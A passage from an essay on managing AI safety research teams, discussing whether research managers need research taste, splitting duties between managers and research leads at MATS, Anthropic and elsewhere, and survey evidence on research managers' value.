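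Kidd forecasts that Amplifiers will soon be the type most in demand because of a different effect of automation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI lowers the technical ability people need to contribute, so a shortage of people who can manage and build networks will hold research back more.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, partly because a skill can become more valuable without being the hardest to find. Both forecasts have the ability to run routine experiments losing value. The employers who spoke to MATS expected both people skills and taste to become more important over the next two to five years, and Kidd thought that checking AI output in critical situations would remain very important.

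Changes in team size would affect which managers to hire. If technical work takes less effort and many more people can contribute, teams will grow and need people who can manage them. If three researchers can instead direct hundreds of AI agents, there will be few people to manage and many results to judge, so a manager without research taste would have little to do.

Baig and colleagues found little evidence that managers could also get taste from the AI models they tested, which were those available by August 2026. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. One cause was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered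 the same question. Since a change of instructions helped this much, the weakness may not last long, and if models do acquire taste, managers will have less need for their own.

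## Splitting the job between a manager and a research lead

Employers who want a great people manager with research experience are trying to hit "two bullseyes", as Kidd put it on The Cognitive Revolution. Suppose one applicant in ten manages people well enough, one in ten understands research well enough, and the two abilities are unrelated. Then only one applicant in a hundred has both. An employer who hires two people instead can choose from a tenth of the applicants for each post. Kidd said that Google does something like this, with some people managing research and others managing the researchers, and that MATS tries to do the same.

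The employer has to pay two salaries, though, and the arrangement works only if each person can do their half without the other's skills.

### Which duties can be separated

Ben Kuhn's *Categories of leadership on technical teams*, adapted from an internal document he wrote for Anthropic, divides a team leader's job into four kinds of work. Overall direction means choosing the right goal and an achievable plan. People management covers hiring, coaching, feedback and performance reviews. Project management means keeping everyone working on the priorities and getting them unstuck. Technical leadership means being responsible for the quality of the technical work. When this is done badly, the team produces bogus results and runs uninformative experiments.

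Kuhn thinks few people are great at all four. New companies often promote their strongest technical person and expect them to do everything. Some succeed, but more often the new manager is weak in at least one area, usually people management, and is too busy with other duties to improve.

Kuhn would usually have one person both set a research team's direction and lead its technical work, because choosing a direction depends heavily on technical intuition. Many engineering teams can set priorities without that intuition, so their managers can choose the direction while a senior engineer leads the technical work.

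Project management is one of the easier duties to hand over as a team grows. Anthropic's inference team, which runs the company's models for users, split into small groups when it passed ten people, and each group's lead managed that group's projects. But Kuhn thinks project management takes considerable knowledge of the field, because a project manager has to follow technical discussions, understand progress reports, and see which tasks depend on others.

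Kuhn also sets a fairly high bar for people managers, while acknowledging that opinions vary widely. They don't need the most technical depth on the team, but they should be able to follow most discussions without slowing them down, and to tell who is right in most debates without relying on someone else's judgment. That takes more than technical literacy. Someone who has spent years managing machine-learning engineers might meet the bar without ever having run a study, but an executive coach almost certainly wouldn't. Kuhn is more relaxed about mentoring, since a senior colleague can give technical advice as long as the manager makes sure people get it.

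If Kuhn is right, a manager who splits the job with a research lead no longer needs research taste, but still needs to understand much of the research.

### MATS, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

At MATS, the mentor provides the direction and technical leadership, and the research manager does most of the other work. MATS adopted this arrangement after a trial in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a mentor who works at Anthropic. Until then, fellows could book sessions with support staff, who mainly helped with planning and productivity and didn't usually meet the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different staff, so nobody noticed when they had the same problem.

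In the trial, a staff member asked each of Perez's fellows every week how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing power they needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The answers went into a weekly report, and Perez said these notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. The staff member didn't need research taste to ask the questions, and Perez could use his own to interpret the answers. ERA, a fellowship on existential risks, divided the work similarly in 2023, with mentors providing subject expertise and research managers overseeing projects.

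Having a separate manager also helps fellows be honest. Mentors help decide who continues in the programme, so fellows may not want to tell them about problems. One mentor said the manager's weekly meetings revealed small doubts and frustrations that the mentor would have noticed much later or not at all.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. MATS staff have said its people managers are distinct from its research leads, and Kidd called the two roles "somewhat distinct". Neither description comes from Google, and neither covers the people managers' technical backgrounds. The example suggests that a large laboratory can divide the job, but not that its people managers lack research backgrounds.

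Anthropic's interpretability team is the best-documented case. Chris Olah set the overall direction and led the technical work, while Shan Carter managed the people and projects. Kuhn explains that Olah had to choose the direction because doing so took intuitive judgement based on deep knowledge of the research. One such judgement was to bet heavily on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The bet led to several major results. But Carter had worked on interpretability research before joining Anthropic, so the pair's success is weak evidence of how a manager from outside the field would have done. The arrangement has changed somewhat since the team split into several smaller ones.

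Anthropic has advertised at least twice for managers to work alongside its interpretability team's research leads. Its 2024 advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, said that the work required research, engineering, project management and people management, and that leading in all four was too much for one person on a larger team. The later advertisement, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, describes a similar partnership but different qualifications.

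| | 2024 advertisement | Later advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Management experience | At least 2 years | At least 2 to 5 years, with a record of leading highly technical teams |
| Technical background | A year of research or engineering is a plus | Machine learning, AI or a related technical field |
| Knowledge of interpretability | Experience with the team's research, or motivation to learn about it | Some familiarity is a plus |
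| Part in setting direction | Helps the research lead to prioritise the work | Partners with the research lead on direction |

In 2024, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team publicly objected to a MATS report that safety teams at the large AI companies wanted Iterators more than Amplifiers. The team saw managers as its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It was struggling to fill the post because it wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, managed people and projects well, and was enthusiastic about the team's research. One of the MATS study's authors replied that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would probably restructure the job to make it less demanding, as DeepMind had done.

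Anthropic was already dividing the job in 2024, and later asked for more technical background rather than less. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, since the shortage may never have become severe enough. Anthropic now has no open posts for managers on the team and is using the later advertisement only to collect expressions of interest. The new wording may also reflect what the team had wanted all along. The 2024 advertisement treated technical experience as a bonus, but a team member mentioned a research or engineering background that same year.

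The later advertisement still suggests that Anthropic thinks the manager needs technical knowledge even when the team has a research lead. Anthropic expects the manager to contribute to complex technical discussions and to maintain "a deep understanding of the team's technical work", but doesn't require a research career. An engineering manager with a background in machine learning could apply without having studied interpretability, but a construction project manager would have little chance.

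### How much of a mentor's time a manager can save

Suppose a mentor has six hours a week for fellows and meets each for half an hour. A research manager spends about 90 minutes a week on each fellow, roughly what Holmes estimated in *About my Job*. Half an hour of this is a meeting, and the rest is follow-up work such as commenting on drafts and refining notes for the mentor. The number of fellows the mentor can take depends on how much of that 90 minutes of work only the mentor can do.

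| Who does the 90 minutes of management | Mentor's time per fellow | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor does all of it | 120 minutes | 3 |
| The mentor does the 30 minutes that need research judgement, and the manager does the rest | 60 minutes | 6 |
| The manager does all of it, because none of it needs research judgement | 30 minutes | 12 |

In the middle case, a manager without research judgement doubles the number of fellows from three to six. A manager who could also handle the last 30 minutes would double it again, to twelve. So an employer who can't find a researcher willing to manage should probably hire someone without research judgement, but would gain a lot from finding the researcher. Small amounts of research judgement also matter. If only ten of the 90 minutes required the mentor, the maximum would fall from twelve fellows to nine.

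Nobody has measured how many of the 90 minutes need research judgement, and the half-hour meeting may be unrealistically short. MATS found that mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, even though nearly all the fellows also saw a research manager. At that rate, six hours would cover only three fellows, even if the manager needed no help.

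The case in which the mentor does everything may also be unrealistic. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have given fellows the extra time themselves, 57% answered "probably not". Without a manager, many of those fellows would have kept their place but gone without the help, so for them a manager means better support rather than more places on the programme.

### Where the arrangement can fail

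When the job is split, a researcher can get conflicting instructions. Three weeks before a conference deadline, the manager might tell a fellow to start writing while the mentor asks for another experiment. Both are doing their jobs, since the manager is supposed to get the project finished and the mentor is supposed to make sure the results are sound. The fellow shouldn't have to choose between them. If the research lead is responsible for direction, as Olah was, the manager should raise the deadline with the lead, who can decide whether the experiment is worth missing the deadline for. Anthropic's later advertisement leaves more room for this conflict than the first, because it makes the manager a partner on direction but doesn't specify who decides when the partners disagree.

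A less visible problem is that the lead may learn about the research second-hand. Holmes summarised meetings for mentors and left out anything sensitive, which protects fellows but means the manager has to decide what matters. In the earlier example of the lie-detecting probe, a manager without research experience might report that the experiment hasn't worked yet but not mention the script that labelled the statements. The mentor would then have no reason to ask about it.

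Performance reviews are harder to divide, since a manager who can't judge the work may reward the wrong people. MATS largely avoids the problem because mentors evaluate the fellows' research. At a lab, the line manager often writes the reviews, and in Anthropic's later job advertisement, the manager is responsible for careers and performance.

Kuhn describes a possible solution from Wave, a mobile-money company where he used to work. Its product managers often had non-technical backgrounds but still managed people, contrary to his usual advice. Each team also had a technical lead, who reported partly to a more senior engineering manager. The product manager and the technical lead each met one-on-one with every team member, and they wrote performance reviews together. Kuhn thinks this worked mostly because the managers could rely heavily on the technical leads for anything that needed technical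 knowledge.

A research team could copy the joint reviews, though they would take some of the lead's time. Protecting a researcher who disagrees with the lead would be harder. At Wave, an engineer who thought the technical lead had judged their work unfairly could presumably have gone to the engineering manager above. On a small research team there may be nobody else to ask, and a manager without research judgement would have to take the lead's word for it. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are better, so the lead's word may not be enough. A review from a second researcher outside the team would help.

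The arrangement is most likely to fail when the lead is too busy. This is probably common in AI safety, since employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior supervisors were scarce. Hiring a manager can make the problem worse if the organisation uses the time saved to recruit more juniors. In the example above, a mentor with twelve fellows has no time left for a thirteenth, or for a fellow whose project suddenly needs two hours of attention.

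Managers tend to take on more of the mentor's role when mentors are less involved. After the main programme, MATS fellows can continue their projects for several months with less frequent mentoring. MATS found that research managers helped fellows more during the 2024 extension than during the main programme, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to work more independently. Fellows valued emotional support and help with planning, which a manager from another industry could have provided, but they also valued discussing and refining technical ideas. Holmes, who managed fellows during a later extension, also noticed that managers had more opportunity to supervise research then. Managers may therefore need research judgement most when the mentor is unavailable.

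Some teams can share technical leadership instead. On Anthropic's inference team, several senior engineers each lead on a different part of the system, so the managers don't depend on any one of them. Kuhn attributes this partly to the team's many senior people, which few AI safety organisations have.

### What fellows and mentors say about research managers

Fellows and mentors have mostly been positive about this arrangement, but none of the MATS surveys described here compares managers who have research backgrounds with those who don't.

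The most recent evidence is an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, in which MATS asked how the programme had helped them. Thirteen named one-to-one support from the MATS team, while 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. These numbers may understate what managers contribute, since a manager who helps a fellow finish a paper also improves the fellow's CV. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that it probably attracted the more successful and engaged alumni.

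The two surveys of the 2024 extension were much smaller, with 16 and 18 respondents. Most found research management very helpful. Some were unsure how to use it, especially junior fellows who had little experience of being managed, and MATS concluded that managers should sometimes be more directive. An experienced manager from another industry might be good at giving that direction.

MATS collected the most detailed evidence in winter 2023–24. On average, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10, and mentors at 7.7. MATS also asked how large a grant they would have wanted in place of the manager's help over the ten weeks. The median answer was $1,000 for fellows and $3,000 for mentors. Fellows estimated that they had accomplished 14% more on average because of their manager (median 10%). All but one of the mentors who answered wanted to keep the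 same manager.

These are the respondents' own guesses about what would have happened without a manager, and people may be generous about someone who has been kind to them. Even so, about 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have supported them better if they hadn't had a manager. One experienced researcher, who was working alone, didn't need help staying on track and thought the meetings were mostly a poor use of time.

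In the same survey, 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. This is the most direct evidence on background in any of the surveys, and it counts somewhat against hiring outsiders, because mentors are well placed to notice what a manager can't do. However, MATS had asked which skills managers could develop, so the mentors were choosing possible improvements rather than reporting failures. The group was also small, since the mentors' total and average valuations imply that about 15 of them answered that question, which makes 40% about six people.

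In summer 2023, before MATS had research managers, its support staff focused on productivity and planning and were less involved in the research itself. In MATS surveys, fellows reported gaining an average of 22 productive hours from this help, compared with 21 from research managers the following winter. The summer fellows valued their support at a median of $750, and the winter fellows at $1,000. These differences are smaller than one might expect if closer involvement in research made support much more useful. But the comparison is rough, because the fellows were different, the summer programme was two weeks shorter, and productive hours don't measure whether fellows spent them on the right experiment.

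MATS could probably make a better comparison with information it already has. The research managers on its staff page include many people with PhDs, but also a former actuary, a former US diplomat, and someone who spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team. MATS (2026) reports having mentors' evaluations of fellows from four recent cohorts, with average scores between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. MATS used these evaluations to study how to select fellows, and the main findings don't mention research managers.

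MATS could start by matching each fellow's evaluation to their manager's background, but the results could be misleading. If MATS gives fellows with difficult technical problems to managers with research experience, those managers could have lower average scores even if they were better at the job. MATS could avoid this by randomly assigning some fellows among managers it considers suitable. If fellows do well under a manager without research experience, it may be because their mentor was always available, so MATS would also need to record how much time each mentor spent with each fellow.
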